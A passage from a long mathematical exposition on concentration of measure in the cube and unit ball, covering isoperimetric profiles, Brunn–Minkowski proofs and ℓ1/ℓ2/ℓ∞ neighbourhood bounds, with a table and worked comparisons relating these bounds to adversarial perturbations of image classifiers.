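and let B be the set where g(x) ≤ 0. Replacing every x_i by 1 − x_i reverses the sign of g, so B has volume 1/2. For a uniformly random x, each cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/2. By the central limit theorem, g(x) is then close to a standard normal variable when n is large.

How far a point lies from B depends on how fast g can change. The squared length of the gradient of g is

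|∇g(x)|² = (2π²/n)·(sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πx_n).

The average of sin² πx over the interval is 1/2, so by the law of large numbers the gradient has length close to π at almost every point of the cube. Moving a distance ε changes the gradient's squared length by at most 2π³ε/√n, which is negligible for large n. A step of length ε from a typical point can therefore lower g by at most about πε. Typical points where g exceeds πε lie outside B_ε, and they make up about 1 − Φ(πε) of the cube's volume.

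Conversely, a typical point where g is slightly below πε can reach B by a step of length ε against the gradient. This step stays inside the cube because sin πx_i vanishes on the faces. The volume outside B_ε therefore tends to 1 − Φ(πε) as n grows.

The table compares the volume outside each set's neighbourhood with the theorem's bound and with the misprinted formula. The columns for the diagonal half-cube and the cosine set give the limits for large n.

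| ε | Theorem: at most | Half-cube | Diagonal half-cube | Cosine set | Misprinted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.377 | above 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.0061 | 0 | 0.00027 | 0.00084 | 0.00030 |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The misprinted formula is false. At ε = 1 it gives an upper limit of 0.00030 on the fraction of the cube outside a set's neighbourhood, but for the cosine set that fraction is 0.00084. The cosine set violates the formula from ε ≈ 0.57 onward, and the violation becomes more severe as ε grows. The diagonal half-cube also violates it from ε ≈ 1.2.

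Of the three sets, the half-cube leaves the most volume outside its ε-expansion up to ε ≈ 0.39, and the cosine set leaves the most for larger ε. The half-cube depends on a single pixel, so an adversary can reach it by changing that pixel by at most 1/2. The cosine set depends on all the pixels, but changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels have little effect, so an adversary has to concentrate the perturbation on pixels of medium brightness.

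The cosine is also the best choice of f among sets of the form f(x₁) + … + f(x_n) ≤ 0, where f is a smooth function on [0,1] with mean 0 and variance 1. By the same argument, about 1 − Φ(cε) of the cube lies more than ε from such a set, where c² is the average of f′(x)², so the best f has the smallest c. The diagonal half-cube corresponds to f(x) = √12·(x − 1/2), which has c = √12. To find the smallest possible c, write f as a sum of terms b_k·√2·cos(kπx) over k ≥ 1. The variance of f is the sum of the b_k², which is 1, and the average of f′² is the sum of k²π²b_k². Therefore c is at least π, with equality only when all the weight is on k = 1, which is the cosine.

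The cosine set also improves a result about how far apart two sets of a given volume can be. Ismailov and colleagues used slices at opposite ends of the diagonal to show that two sets of volume 1% can be about 1.34 apart, and they proved an upper bound of 1.86. The sets where g ≤ −2.33 and g ≥ 2.33 each have volume about 1%, and they are about 1.48 apart after we discard a negligible set of points where the gradient is unusually large.

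### The exponent at large distances

The theorem's bound decays like e^(−πε²), while the volume outside the cosine set's neighbourhood decays like e^(−π²ε²/2). The coefficients of ε² are 3.14 and 4.93. A different inequality shows that, at large distances, the second coefficient is correct for every set that fills half the cube.

A logarithmic Sobolev inequality compares how unevenly a probability density spreads with how steeply it varies. On the interval [0,1], it states that every smooth positive density ρ satisfies

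∫ ρ′(x)²/ρ(x) dx ≥ 2π² ∫ ρ(x) ln ρ(x) dx.

The integral on the right is the relative entropy D, which is 0 for the uniform density and grows as ρ becomes more concentrated. In the earlier paper on large deviations, Yu credits the constant π² to Ghang, Martin and Waruhiu (2014). The function that made the cosine set grow slowly also shows that no larger constant works. If ρ(x) = 1 + δ·cos πx with δ small, the left-hand integral is about π²δ²/2 and the right-hand one is about δ²/4, so the two sides nearly agree.

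If an inequality of this type holds on each factor of a product space, it holds on the product with the same constant, so π² also works for the cube in every dimension. Otto and Villani showed that such an inequality limits how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another. In the cube, turning the uniform distribution into any distribution with relative entropy D requires moving mass a root-mean-square distance of at most √(2D)/π.

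A method of Katalin Marton turns this into a statement about neighbourhoods. Let A have volume at least 1/2, and let w be the volume of the set outside A_ε. The uniform distribution on a set of volume v has relative entropy ln(1/v). Moving mass from A to the uniform distribution on the whole cube therefore requires a distance of at most √(2 ln 2)/π ≈ 0.375, and moving it from there to the set outside A_ε requires at most √(2 ln(1/w))/π. The total must be at least ε, since every point outside A_ε is at least that far from A. Solving for w gives

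w ≤ exp(−(π²/2)·(ε − 0.375)²) for ε > 0.375.

Because of the shift by 0.375, this bound is weaker than the Gaussian one at moderate distances. At ε = 1 it is 0.145, while the Gaussian bound is 0.0061. It becomes the stronger bound at ε ≈ 2.5. For large ε its exponent matches the cosine set's to leading order, so π²/2 is the best coefficient that holds in all dimensions.

### The isoperimetric profile of the cube

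Each gap between the theorem and the test sets has a counterpart in the isoperimetric profile, the smallest boundary area possible at each volume. Only the part of the boundary in the cube's interior counts. The slab where x₁ ≤ v has volume v and boundary area 1 for every v between 0 and 1, so the profile never exceeds 1.

Taking ε to 0 in the theorem shows that a set of volume v has a boundary of at least √(2π)·I(v), where I is the Gaussian profile. At v = 1/2 this equals 1, so no set of volume one half has a smaller boundary than the half-cube, which Hugo Hadwiger proved in 1972. The smallest possible boundary at a given volume never increases with n, because any set can be extended to a higher dimension with the same volume and boundary.

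One might expect the profile to approach √(2π)·I(v) as n grows, since the profile of the sphere, suitably rescaled, does approach I(v). But Glaudo (2023), in *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube*, proved that the limit stays strictly above √(2π)·I(v) at every volume other than 0, 1/2 and 1. The reason lies in the map T. The boundary area of a set E in the cube is √(2π) times the Gaussian boundary measure of T⁻¹(E), after weighting each boundary point z by

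√(ν₁²·e^(z₁²) + … + ν_n²·e^(z_n²)),

where ν is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. This weight is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if z_i = 0 in every coordinate where ν_i is not 0.

E attains the lower bound only if T⁻¹(E) is a half-space and the weight is 1 everywhere on its boundary. Only a cut through the origin perpendicular to a coordinate axis satisfies both conditions, and T sends it to a half-cube. Shifting the cut to z₁ = a makes the Gaussian boundary smaller, but the weight becomes e^(a²/2), which cancels the reduction exactly. Tilting the cut towards the diagonal is worse in high dimension, because the weight becomes the square root of the average of e^(z_i²). This average grows without limit because e^(z²) has an infinite mean. Glaudo shows that even sets that are only close to half-spaces exceed the bound by an amount that does not vanish as n grows.

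Yu used sets like the cosine set to prove that the limiting profile is at most π·I(v). This upper bound is √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the lower bound, so in high dimension the Gaussian bound on boundary area is at most about a fifth below the true minimum.

### Corners, edges and slabs

In the square, the sets with the smallest boundary for a given area are quarter-discs around a corner, slabs along a side, and the complements of these. The natural conjecture for the n-dimensional cube is that the best set is always a neighbourhood of a corner, an edge or some higher-dimensional face, or the complement of one. In three dimensions, the best set would then be an eighth of a ball around a corner up to volume 4π/81 ≈ 0.155, a quarter-cylinder around an edge from there to 1/π ≈ 0.318, and a slab from there to 1/2.

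The conjecture remains open even in three dimensions. *Isoperimetric Inequalities on Slabs with applications to Cubes and Gaussian Slabs* (Emanuel Milman, 2024) confirmed the three-dimensional case for volumes up to about 0.1206. The hardest volume appears to be 1/π, where the quarter-cylinder and the slab both have boundary area 1. Ros reports a more complicated surface enclosing the same volume with area 1.017.

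Milman shows that the conjecture is false for every n ≥ 10, because there are volumes at which none of the conjectured sets is best. The cosine sets are concrete counterexamples when n is large enough, because π·I(v) is smaller than the boundary of every corner, edge or face neighbourhood at volumes below about 0.016. In any fixed dimension, a piece of a ball around a corner is still best at small enough volumes, but the volume below which this holds tends to 0 as n grows.

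Yu (2026) proved in *Sharp Small-Volume Isoperimetry from Log-Sobolev Inequalities* that the limiting profile is π·v·√(2 ln(1/v)) to leading order as v tends to 0, which matches the upper bound π·I(v). The proof uses a set A of volume v with the smallest possible boundary. If h is the boundary area divided by v, the r-neighbourhood of A has volume at most v·e^(hr).

Yu then applies the logarithmic Sobolev inequality to a density that decreases with distance from A, in proportion to e^(−s·h·d(x, A)) with s slightly above 1. The logarithm of this density has slope at most s·h, so the left-hand side of the inequality is at most s²h². The relative entropy is at least ln(1/v) minus a constant C that depends only on s. Combining the two gives

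h ≥ (π/s)·√(2(ln(1/v) − C)).

Letting v tend to 0 and then s tend to 1 gives the result. Yu used ChatGPT 6 to prove the lemma behind these estimates.

This formula applies to volumes that are small but do not shrink too quickly with n. If the volume is e^(−αn) for some fixed α, the Gaussian bound can be far too low. Yu's paper on large deviations shows that for α ≥ 1/2 and large n, the boundary area divided by the volume is at least about 1.91·e^α·√n, while the Gaussian bound gives √(2π)·√(2α)·√n. For α = 2, these are about 14.1√n and 5.0√n.

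The bound on neighbourhoods is weak in the same way for the corner box of volume 2^(−784) in 784 dimensions. The theorem guarantees that the box's neighbourhood fills half the cube only once the distance reaches 13.1, but the neighbourhood already does so at about 5.7.

### The plateau around one half

Slabs are optimal when the volume v is near 1/2. Glaudo proved that in each dimension n the profile equals 1 on some interval around 1/2, but the proof gave no width for the interval, so it could have shrunk to nothing as n grew. In October 2026, Yu proved that the profile equals 1 in every dimension whenever v differs from 1/2 by at most 6.25 × 10⁻¹², and that only slabs attain this value.

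First, suppose a set has boundary area at most 1 and volume v close to 1/2. Yu pulls the set back to Gaussian space and uses a stability theorem there to show that it differs from some slab by a volume of at most 40·√|v − 1/2|. Second, any set that differs from a slab of the same volume by at most 10⁻⁴ has boundary area at least 1. Together, these steps prove the bound for |v − 1/2| ≤ 6.25 × 10⁻¹², since 40·√(6.25 × 10⁻¹²) = 10⁻⁴.

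The true plateau is probably much wider. Yu conjectures that the limiting profile is the smallest of seven quantities: π·I(v), the slab's boundary of 1, and the boundaries of corner balls in two to six dimensions, extended along the remaining coordinates. If so, the plateau would run from 1/π to 1 − 1/π. The table compares the conjectured profile with the Gaussian lower bound.

| Volume | Gaussian lower bound | Conjectured profile | Set |
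|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Half-cube |
| 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.971 | Quarter-disc in two coordinates |
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.521 | Eighth of a ball in three coordinates |
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.084 | Cosine set, in the limit of large n |

A proof of this conjecture would also tighten the neighbourhood theorem. As ε increases, the volume of A_ε grows at a rate at least equal to the profile at its current volume. On the conjectured plateau the profile is 1, so the half-cube would have the smallest neighbourhood of any set of volume one half for all ε up to about 0.18. For larger ε, the conjectured profile would lower the upper bound on the volume outside A_ε from 0.105 to 0.083 at ε = 0.5, and from 0.0061 to 0.0016 at ε = 1. The cosine set leaves a volume of 0.00084 outside at ε = 1, so no upper bound that holds in every dimension can be smaller than that.

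## The bound for the unit ball and three ways to reach it

The unit ball has diameter 2 in every dimension, and its bound, unlike the cube's, improves as n grows. For any measurable subset A of the ball with μ(A) ≥ 1/2, and for every ε > 0,

1 − μ(A_ε) ≤ C·e^(−cnε²),

where C and c are constants that do not depend on n, ε or A.

A proof that uses only volumes gives C = 2 and c = 1/4. A second proof projects a sphere onto the ball and gives C = 1/2 and c = 1/2. With these better constants, at least 99% of the ball lies within 0.10 of A when n = 784. The distance falls to 0.050 for a 32 × 32 colour image (n = 3,072) and to 0.0072 when n = 150,528. A third proof starts from the exact shapes that have the smallest boundary in the ball.

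### The Brunn–Minkowski inequality

The first proof compares the volumes of two sets with the volume of their sum. For sets S and T in n-dimensional space, S + T is the set of all sums of a point of S and a point of T. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, dates to 1887, says that

vol(S + T)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + vol(T)^(1/n)

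for all non-empty S and T. Two balls give equality, because the sum of balls of radius r and s is a ball of radius r + s.

Klartag presents Hadwiger and Ohmann's proof of the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which begins with boxes. If S and T are boxes with parallel edges of lengths a₁, …, a_n and b₁, …, b_n, then S + T is a box with edges a_i + b_i. Dividing the inequality by vol(S + T)^(1/n) turns the right side into the sum of two geometric means, one of the ratios a_i/(a_i + b_i) and the other of the ratios b_i/(a_i + b_i). A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two arithmetic means add up to 1, so the right side is at most 1 and the inequality holds for boxes.

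The next case is that of sets made of finitely many disjoint boxes, by induction on the total number of boxes. Suppose S has at least two. Some flat cut parallel to the faces separates two of them, and it splits S into S₁ and S₂, which contain fractions λ and 1 − λ of its volume. Slide a parallel cut through T until it splits T in the same proportions, into T₁ and T₂. The pairs S₁, T₁ and S₂, T₂ each contain fewer boxes than S and T together, so the inequality already holds for both pairs. The sums S₁ + T₁ and S₂ + T₂ lie on opposite sides of a flat cut, so they do not overlap, and their volumes add up to at least

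(λ + (1 − λ))·(vol(S)^(1/n) + vol(T)^(1/n))^n.

This proves the inequality for unions of boxes, and approximation extends it to general sets.

The ball theorem needs only a weaker version of the inequality. Halving all lengths and replacing the arithmetic mean on the right by the smaller geometric mean gives

vol((S + T)/2) ≥ √(vol(S)·vol(T)),

where (S + T)/2 is the set of midpoints between a point of S and a point of T.

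### First proof: midpoints lie deep inside the ball

Arias-de-Reyna, Ball and Villa, in *Concentration of the Distance in Finite Dimensional Normed Spaces*, prove the theorem in a few lines. Let B be the part of the ball outside A_ε, and take a point a in A and a point b in B. The two points are more than ε apart. The parallelogram law says that |a + b|² + |a − b|² = 2|a|² + 2|b|², so

|(a + b)/2|² = (|a|² + |b|²)/2 − |a − b|²/4 ≤ 1 − ε²/4.

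Every midpoint therefore lies in the smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), whose share of the unit ball's volume is (1 − ε²/4)^(n/2). By the midpoint inequality, √(μ(A)·μ(B)) is at most this share. Squaring gives

μ(A)·μ(B) ≤ (1 − ε²/4)^n ≤ e^(−nε²/4).

Since μ(A) ≥ 1/2, it follows that μ(B) ≤ 2e^(−nε²/4).

For ε = 0.1 the smaller ball has radius 0.99875, but in 784 dimensions it contains only about 37% of the unit ball's volume. The product μ(A)·μ(B) is then at most 0.14, and B fills at most 28% of the unit ball.

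HDS's *Exercise 3.11* (2020), an online solution to a textbook exercise, follows the same steps but misprints ε² as ε⁴ in two places.

A midpoint argument gives a smaller exponent than the true one for the ball, and unequal weights recover most of the difference. Keith Ball's *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997) describes the same effect in Gaussian space, where a midpoint argument gives the exponent ε²/4. Ball credits Talagrand with observing that unequal weights bring the exponent as close as one wishes to ε²/2.

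In the unit ball, replace the midpoint by (1 − λ)a + λb, with λ between 0 and 1. The squared length of this point is at most 1 − λ(1 − λ)ε², and the weighted form of the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives

μ(A)^(1−λ)·μ(B)^λ ≤ e^(−nλ(1−λ)ε²/2).

Solving for μ(B) with μ(A) ≥ 1/2 gives a bound of 2^((1−λ)/λ)·e^(−n(1−λ)ε²/2). A small λ improves the exponent but makes the constant in front very large. The best choice of λ yields

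μ(B) ≤ exp(−(n/2)·(ε − √(2 ln 2/n))²) for ε > √(2 ln 2/n).

This bound has the same form as the one from Marton's method for the cube, with the correct leading coefficient and a shift in the distance. The shift is 0.042 when n = 784, which is significant at ε = 0.1.

### Second proof: the ball as the shadow of a sphere

The second proof uses the sphere S^(n+1), which lies in n + 2 dimensions. If a point is uniformly random on this sphere, its first n coordinates form a uniformly random point in the n-dimensional unit ball.

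To see this, thicken the sphere to a shell of points whose distance from the origin is between 1 and 1 + h. Write each point as (x, y), where x contains the first n coordinates and y the last two. For a fixed x inside the unit ball, the possible values of y form a ring in the plane. Its inner radius is √(1 − |x|²) and its outer radius is √((1 + h)² − |x|²), so its area is

π·((1 + h)² − |x|²) − π·(1 − |x|²) = π·((1 + h)² − 1).

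The |x|² terms cancel, so the same amount of the shell lies above every point x of the ball. As h shrinks to 0, the shell becomes the sphere and the result follows. The proof needs exactly two extra coordinates because the volume of a ball is proportional to its squared radius only in the plane.

Now take a subset A of the ball with μ(A) ≥ 1/2, and let Ã be the set of points on the sphere whose first n coordinates form a point of A. Ã covers the same fraction of the sphere as A does of the ball. As in the derivation of the Gaussian inequality from the sphere, dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so A_ε fills at least as large a fraction of the ball as the neighbourhood of Ã fills of the sphere. The spherical estimate of Aubrun and colleagues, with n + 2 in place of n, gives

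1 − μ(A_ε) ≤ ½·e^(−(n+2)ε²/2).

The estimate holds for spheres in three or more dimensions, so this bound holds for every n ≥ 1.

When n = 1, the ball is the interval [−1, 1] and the sphere is the ordinary sphere in three dimensions. The strip of the sphere between heights t and t + dt has circumference 2π√(1 − t²) and width dt/√(1 − t²). Its area is 2π·dt at every height, so the height of a random point on the sphere is uniform on [−1, 1], which agrees with the projection result.

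The worst subset of the interval is the half at one end, such as [−1, 0], which leaves a fraction (1 − ε)/2 outside its neighbourhood. At ε = 0.5 that fraction is 0.25, while the bound allows up to 0.34. The first proof gives a limit above 1 here, which does not constrain a fraction.

The projection gives a sharper result if we keep the exact measure of the spherical cap instead of its exponential estimate. A straight-line distance of ε on the sphere corresponds to an angle θ with 2 sin(θ/2) = ε. The part of the sphere more than θ beyond a half-sphere is the set where the first coordinate exceeds sin θ, which equals ε√(1 − ε²/4). It projects onto the part of the ball with the same condition. So, for ε up to √2,

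1 − μ(A_ε) ≤ μ{x : x₁ > ε√(1 − ε²/4)}.

The half-ball x₁ ≤ 0 leaves exactly μ{x : x₁ > ε} outside its ε-neighbourhood. The upper bound for all sets therefore differs from the value for this half-ball only by the factor √(1 − ε²/4), which is 0.99875 at ε = 0.1.

### Third route: the sets with the smallest boundary

A complete list of isoperimetric sets is known for the ball but not for the cube. Ismailov and colleagues take it from Ros. The boundary of an isoperimetric set in the ball is either a flat cut through the centre or a piece of a sphere that meets the ball's surface at right angles. As with the cube, only the boundary inside the ball counts.

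Frank Morgan's *Convex Body Isoperimetric Conjecture* credits the first proof to Burago and Maz'ya in 1967 and sketches a simpler one. For each volume, a surface of least area exists. Symmetrising the enclosed region around an axis makes this surface meet the ball's surface in a single circle, or the higher-dimensional equivalent, and the surface must then be a spherical cap. It must also meet the ball's surface at right angles, because otherwise shifting its edge slightly would reduce its area.

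The right angle determines the cap once we know where its rim is. If the rim is at an angle θ above the equator x₁ = 0, the cap belongs to a sphere of radius cot θ whose centre is at distance 1/sin θ from the origin. It cuts off the set

L_θ = {x : 2x₁ > (1 + |x|²)·sin θ}.

The cap bulges towards the centre of the ball. For θ = 0.1, its rim is at height 0.0998 and its lowest point, on the axis, is at height 0.0500. When θ is 0, the cap is flat and L_θ is a half-ball.

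For every volume, one of these shapes has the smallest possible boundary, so we can follow the growth of A_ε as we did in Gaussian space. As θ increases, each point x of the cap moves perpendicular to the cap at speed (1 + |x|²)/2. This speed is 1 at the rim and lower everywhere else, so the volume of L_θ falls at a rate no greater than the area of the cap.

The volume outside A_ε, by contrast, falls at a rate no smaller than the area of the cap that cuts off the same volume. It starts at 1/2 or less, and L_θ starts at exactly 1/2. Therefore

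1 − μ(A_ε) ≤ μ(L_ε) for ε < π/2.

This route takes more work than the projection. It requires the existence of a least-area surface, the symmetrisation and the argument about angles. Even with these, the volume of L_ε has no simple formula. To estimate it, Ismailov and colleagues split L_θ at the plane through the rim and show that the part on the centre's side has negligible volume in high dimension.

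The resulting bound is also slightly weaker. The set L_ε contains every point with x₁ > sin ε, and sin ε is smaller than the projection's threshold of ε√(1 − ε²/4). Ismailov and colleagues point out that some loss is unavoidable when we integrate the smallest boundary area, because A_ε need not have the best shape for its volume. The half-ball has the smallest possible boundary for its volume, but its neighbourhoods also have flat boundaries, and a flat cut away from the centre no longer minimises the boundary area.

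The exact shapes are more useful for questions about boundary area and the distance between two small sets. Ismailov and colleagues use them to find the greatest distance between two sets of equal volume as n grows. If each set fills a fraction v < 1/2 of the unit ball, this distance is 2|Φ⁻¹(v)|/√n to leading order. For two sets that each fill 1% of the ball in 784 dimensions, it is about 0.17.

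### The bounds at ε = 0.1

For ε = 0.1, the table gives each argument's upper bound on the fraction of the ball outside A_ε, and the actual fraction when A is the flat half-ball.

| | n = 784 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Brunn–Minkowski with midpoints | 0.28 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Brunn–Minkowski with the best weights | 0.27 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Projection, exponential form | 0.0098 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Caps at right angles, μ(L_ε) | 0.00256 | 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ |
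| Projection, exact cap | 0.00252 | 1.43 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Flat half-ball | 0.00249 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁸ |

Shafahi and colleagues use the constant √(π/8) and a slightly smaller exponent in their spherical bound. With these, the exponential form gives 0.012 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

The two simple exponential bounds differ by a factor of about 29 at n = 784 and almost 9,000 at n = 3,072. The distances they require differ less. To guarantee that at most 1% of the 784-dimensional ball lies outside A_ε, the midpoint bound requires ε = 0.164 and the projection bound requires ε = 0.100. Doubling the exponent reduces the required distance by a factor of √2, and the better constant accounts for the rest of the reduction.

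At ε = 0.1, the half-ball is within about 1% of the worst possible set for n = 784 and within about 4% for n = 3,072, but it is not the worst set at larger distances. For fixed ε below 1 and growing n, the fraction outside its ε-neighbourhood decays roughly like (1 − ε²)^(n/2), while the exact projection bound decays more slowly, like (1 − ε²/2)^n.

Hollowing out the half-ball nearly closes this gap. We remove all points within 1 − δ of the centre, for a small δ, and move the flat cut very slightly to restore the volume to one half. The removed core has a volume of only (1 − δ)^n. From a point on the ball's surface at height s, the nearest point of the original half-ball is straight below, at distance √(1 − s²) from the centre. If that point was in the core, the adversary now has to take a longer step to reach the remaining shell. With δ small enough, the rate of decay is as close as we like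 to that of the projection bound.

### Why volume near the surface is not enough

A common explanation of high-dimensional geometry is that nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The points within 1 − δ of the centre fill only (1 − δ)^n of the ball, so a surface layer of thickness 0.01 contains 99.96% of the volume when n = 784. Ismailov and colleagues recall a question that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold liked to put to students. What share of a 100-dimensional watermelon is pulp, if the watermelon is 1 metre across and its crust is 1 centimetre thick? The pulp has 0.98 times the radius of the whole, so its share is 0.98^100, or about 13%. (Ismailov and colleagues give 1 − e^(−1), about 63%, which is approximately the crust's share if the radius is 1 metre.)

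The concentration of volume in the surface layer does not by itself imply the ball theorem. Two points in the layer can be almost 2 apart, and their distances from the centre do not determine how close one is to a set that contains the other.

A cylinder shows that the implication fails. It consists of all points (x, y) where x lies in the n-dimensional unit ball and y is a number between −1 and 1. Shrinking the cylinder by a factor of 1 − δ multiplies its volume by (1 − δ)^(n+1), so when n is large, nearly all of its volume lies near its surface too. But the ε-neighbourhood of the lower half, where y ≤ 0, reaches only to y = ε. This leaves out a fraction (1 − ε)/2 of the cylinder, which is 45% at ε = 0.1 for every n. Most of the volume is near the curved side, but y is still uniformly distributed. Arias-de-Reyna and colleagues use this cylinder to show that the distance between two random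 points need not concentrate near a single value in high dimension.

The layer is still useful for moving between the ball and the sphere. Klartag, following Gromov and Milman, deduces concentration on the sphere from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality by extending each subset of the sphere inward to a depth of 1/n. The whole layer of that depth holds about 63% of the ball's volume, so the thickened sets are large enough for the midpoint argument. That argument works because the ball is round, so the midpoint of two distant points lies well below the surface.

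Arias-de-Reyna and colleagues measure a body's roundness by its modulus of convexity δ(ε), the smallest depth below the surface at which the midpoint of two points in the body can lie when the points are at least ε apart. They measure both depth and distance in the norm whose unit ball is the body. They prove that if a set fills at least half of the body, less than a fraction 2e^(−2nδ(ε)) of the body lies outside the set's ε-neighbourhood. For the Euclidean ball, δ(ε) = 1 − √(1 − ε²/4), which is at least ε²/8, so the theorem again gives the bound 2e^(−nε²/4). For the cylinder, δ(ε) is 0 because two distant points on its flat top have a midpoint also on the top, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

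## Perturbations measured by total change, largest change or number of pixels changed

The cube theorem measures a perturbation by its ℓ2 length. Many attacks on image classifiers instead limit the total change over all pixels (ℓ1), the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), or the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). ℓ1 and ℓ0 perturbations that are small compared with the cube's diameter can reach nearly every point from any set that fills half the cube, but this does not hold for ℓ∞ perturbations.

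### Total change

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a step of ℓ2 length r has ℓ1 length at most r√n, with equality when every pixel changes by the same amount. Every point within ℓ2 distance ε/√n of a set A is therefore within ℓ1 distance ε of it. If A fills at least half the cube, the cube theorem then limits the volume outside its ℓ1 neighbourhood A_ε to

1 − Φ(√(2π/n)·ε) ≤ ½·e^(−πε²/n).

The ℓ1 diameter of the cube is n, but the bound requires an ε of only 0.93√n to cover 99% of the cube. That is 26 when n = 784, or 0.033 per pixel if the change is spread equally. When n = 150,528, it is 360, or 0.0024 per value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

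Shafahi and colleagues give one formula for all ℓp distances. With their misprint corrected, the exponent is πε²·n^(1−2/p) for p between 1 and 2, and πε² for every larger p.

The ℓ1 problem also has an exact solution, unlike the ℓ2 problem. Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader solved it on a lattice, where one step changes one coordinate by one unit. They ordered the lattice points by coordinate sum, with a rule for ties, and showed that for any N and t, the first N points have the smallest t-step neighbourhood of any set of N points. As the lattice becomes finer, the result carries over to the cube, where the diagonal cut x₁ + … + x_n ≤ c has the smallest ℓ1 neighbourhood among all sets of the same volume, for every ε.

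The ℓ1 distance from a point to a diagonal cut is the excess of its coordinate sum over c. For a set that fills half the cube, the volume outside A_ε is therefore at most the probability that the sum of n random coordinates exceeds n/2 by more than ε. This probability is about 1 − Φ(√(12/n)·ε) for large n. It is at most e^(−6ε²/n) for every n, because the exponential moments of a centred uniform variable never exceed those of a normal variable with the same variance, 1/12.

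The correct coefficient in the exponent is thus 6, whereas the comparison with ℓ2 gives π. This reduces the distance needed to cover 99% of the cube from 0.93√n to 0.67√n, or 18.8 when n = 784. The misprinted coefficient, 2π ≈ 6.28, is slightly larger than 6, so the misprinted formula is also false for ℓ1.

The cosine set grows more slowly than the diagonal half-cube in ℓ2 distance but faster in ℓ1 distance. An ℓ1 adversary can concentrate all of its allowed change on pixels of medium brightness, where each unit of change has the most effect.

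Ismailov and colleagues used the lattice theorem to find how far apart two sets of equal volume v < 1/2 can be. To leading order, the greatest ℓ1 distance is 2|Φ⁻¹(v)|·√(n/12), which is 1.34√n when each set has volume 1%.

### Largest change

The largest coordinate change in a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ2 length, so the ℓ2 neighbourhood of a set lies inside its ℓ∞ neighbourhood of the same radius. The bound Φ(a + √(2π)·ε) therefore also holds for ℓ∞. But ℓ∞ budgets are much smaller than ℓ2 budgets. A common choice, ε = 8/255, lets every pixel change by up to 8 brightness levels. With that budget, the bound implies that the neighbourhood of a set of volume one half fills at least 53.1% of the cube.

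The half-cube x₁ ≤ 1/2 shows that the theorem's ℓ∞ bound cannot be improved substantially, even though an ℓ∞ adversary can change all n pixels at once. At ε = 8/255 and n = 784, the ℓ2 length of such a change can reach 0.88. But a point with x₁ above 1/2 + ε stays outside the half-cube however the adversary changes the other 783 pixels. The half-cube's ε-neighbourhood therefore has volume 1/2 + ε, which is 53.137% at ε = 8/255, while the theorem guarantees 53.134%.

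The small remaining difference comes from the proof. *Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions* (Barthe and Huou, 2014) gives a formula for the rate at which a set's ℓ∞ neighbourhood begins to grow. The rate is found by adding up the absolute values of the coordinates of the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at each point, then integrating this sum over the boundary. The sum is 1 where the boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis and √n where it is perpendicular to the long diagonal. In 784 dimensions, the half-cube's neighbourhood grows at a rate of 1, while the diagonal half-cube's starts growing at a rate of about 39.

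Bollobás and Leader also found the sets with the lowest ℓ∞ growth rate, while studying how to choose a given number of grid points so that as few edges as possible lead out of the chosen set. *Isoperimetry in integer lattices* (2017) notes that when the set is a large part of the grid, half the grid has fewer outgoing edges than a cube with the same number of points. Each outgoing edge crosses a face perpendicular to an axis, so counting these edges measures the ℓ∞ growth rate.

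According to *A sharp isoperimetric bound for convex bodies*, the sets that grow most slowly for their volume in the continuous version restrict k of the coordinates to an interval [0, s] and leave the others free. Such a set has volume v = s^k and growth rate k·v^(1−1/k). For volumes between 1/4 and 1/2, the lowest rate is 1, at k = 1. Taking complements gives the same lowest rate for volumes between 1/2 and 3/4.

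The volume of the ℓ∞ ε-neighbourhood of a set of volume one half grows at a rate of at least 1 in ε until the neighbourhood fills three quarters of the cube. The half-cube's neighbourhood grows at exactly that rate, so for every ε up to 1/4, no set of volume one half has a smaller ℓ∞ ε-neighbourhood than the half-cube.

At larger distances, restricting more than one pixel keeps the neighbourhood smaller. The set where at least one of the first two pixels is brighter than 0.707 fills half the cube, and its neighbourhood does not cover 99% until ε = 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the half-cube. Integrating the lowest growth rates shows that ε = 0.69 is enough for every set of volume one half, whereas the ℓ2 theorem gives 0.93. Either distance would let an adversary turn most images into uniform grey.

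The guarantee is somewhat stronger for small decision regions. Shafahi and colleagues point out that with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, at least one region fills no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a region has volume 1/1000, the theorem guarantees that at least 23% of it lies within ℓ∞ distance 8/255 of another label. No theorem could guarantee more than 46% for every region of this volume, because the region where seven chosen pixels all have brightness below 0.373 has this volume, and 54% of it is farther than 8/255 from any other label.

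Shafahi and colleagues also observe that the ℓ∞ guarantees are much stronger on the unit sphere than on the cube. This is partly because coordinates on the sphere are smaller. In 784 dimensions a typical coordinate has size 0.036, so a change of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 is almost as large as the coordinate itself.

### Why the weak ℓ∞ bound does not imply robustness

The half-cube resists ℓ∞ perturbations because it depends on a single pixel. A classifier that uses only one pixel is robust at most inputs, but it cannot recognise what an image shows. The weak bound shows that some division of the cube is robust, but not that any robust division matches the labels people give to images.

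Regions that depend on many pixels can behave very differently. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give the distance from a point to a half-space in any ℓp distance. For the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0 and a point x outside it, the distance is

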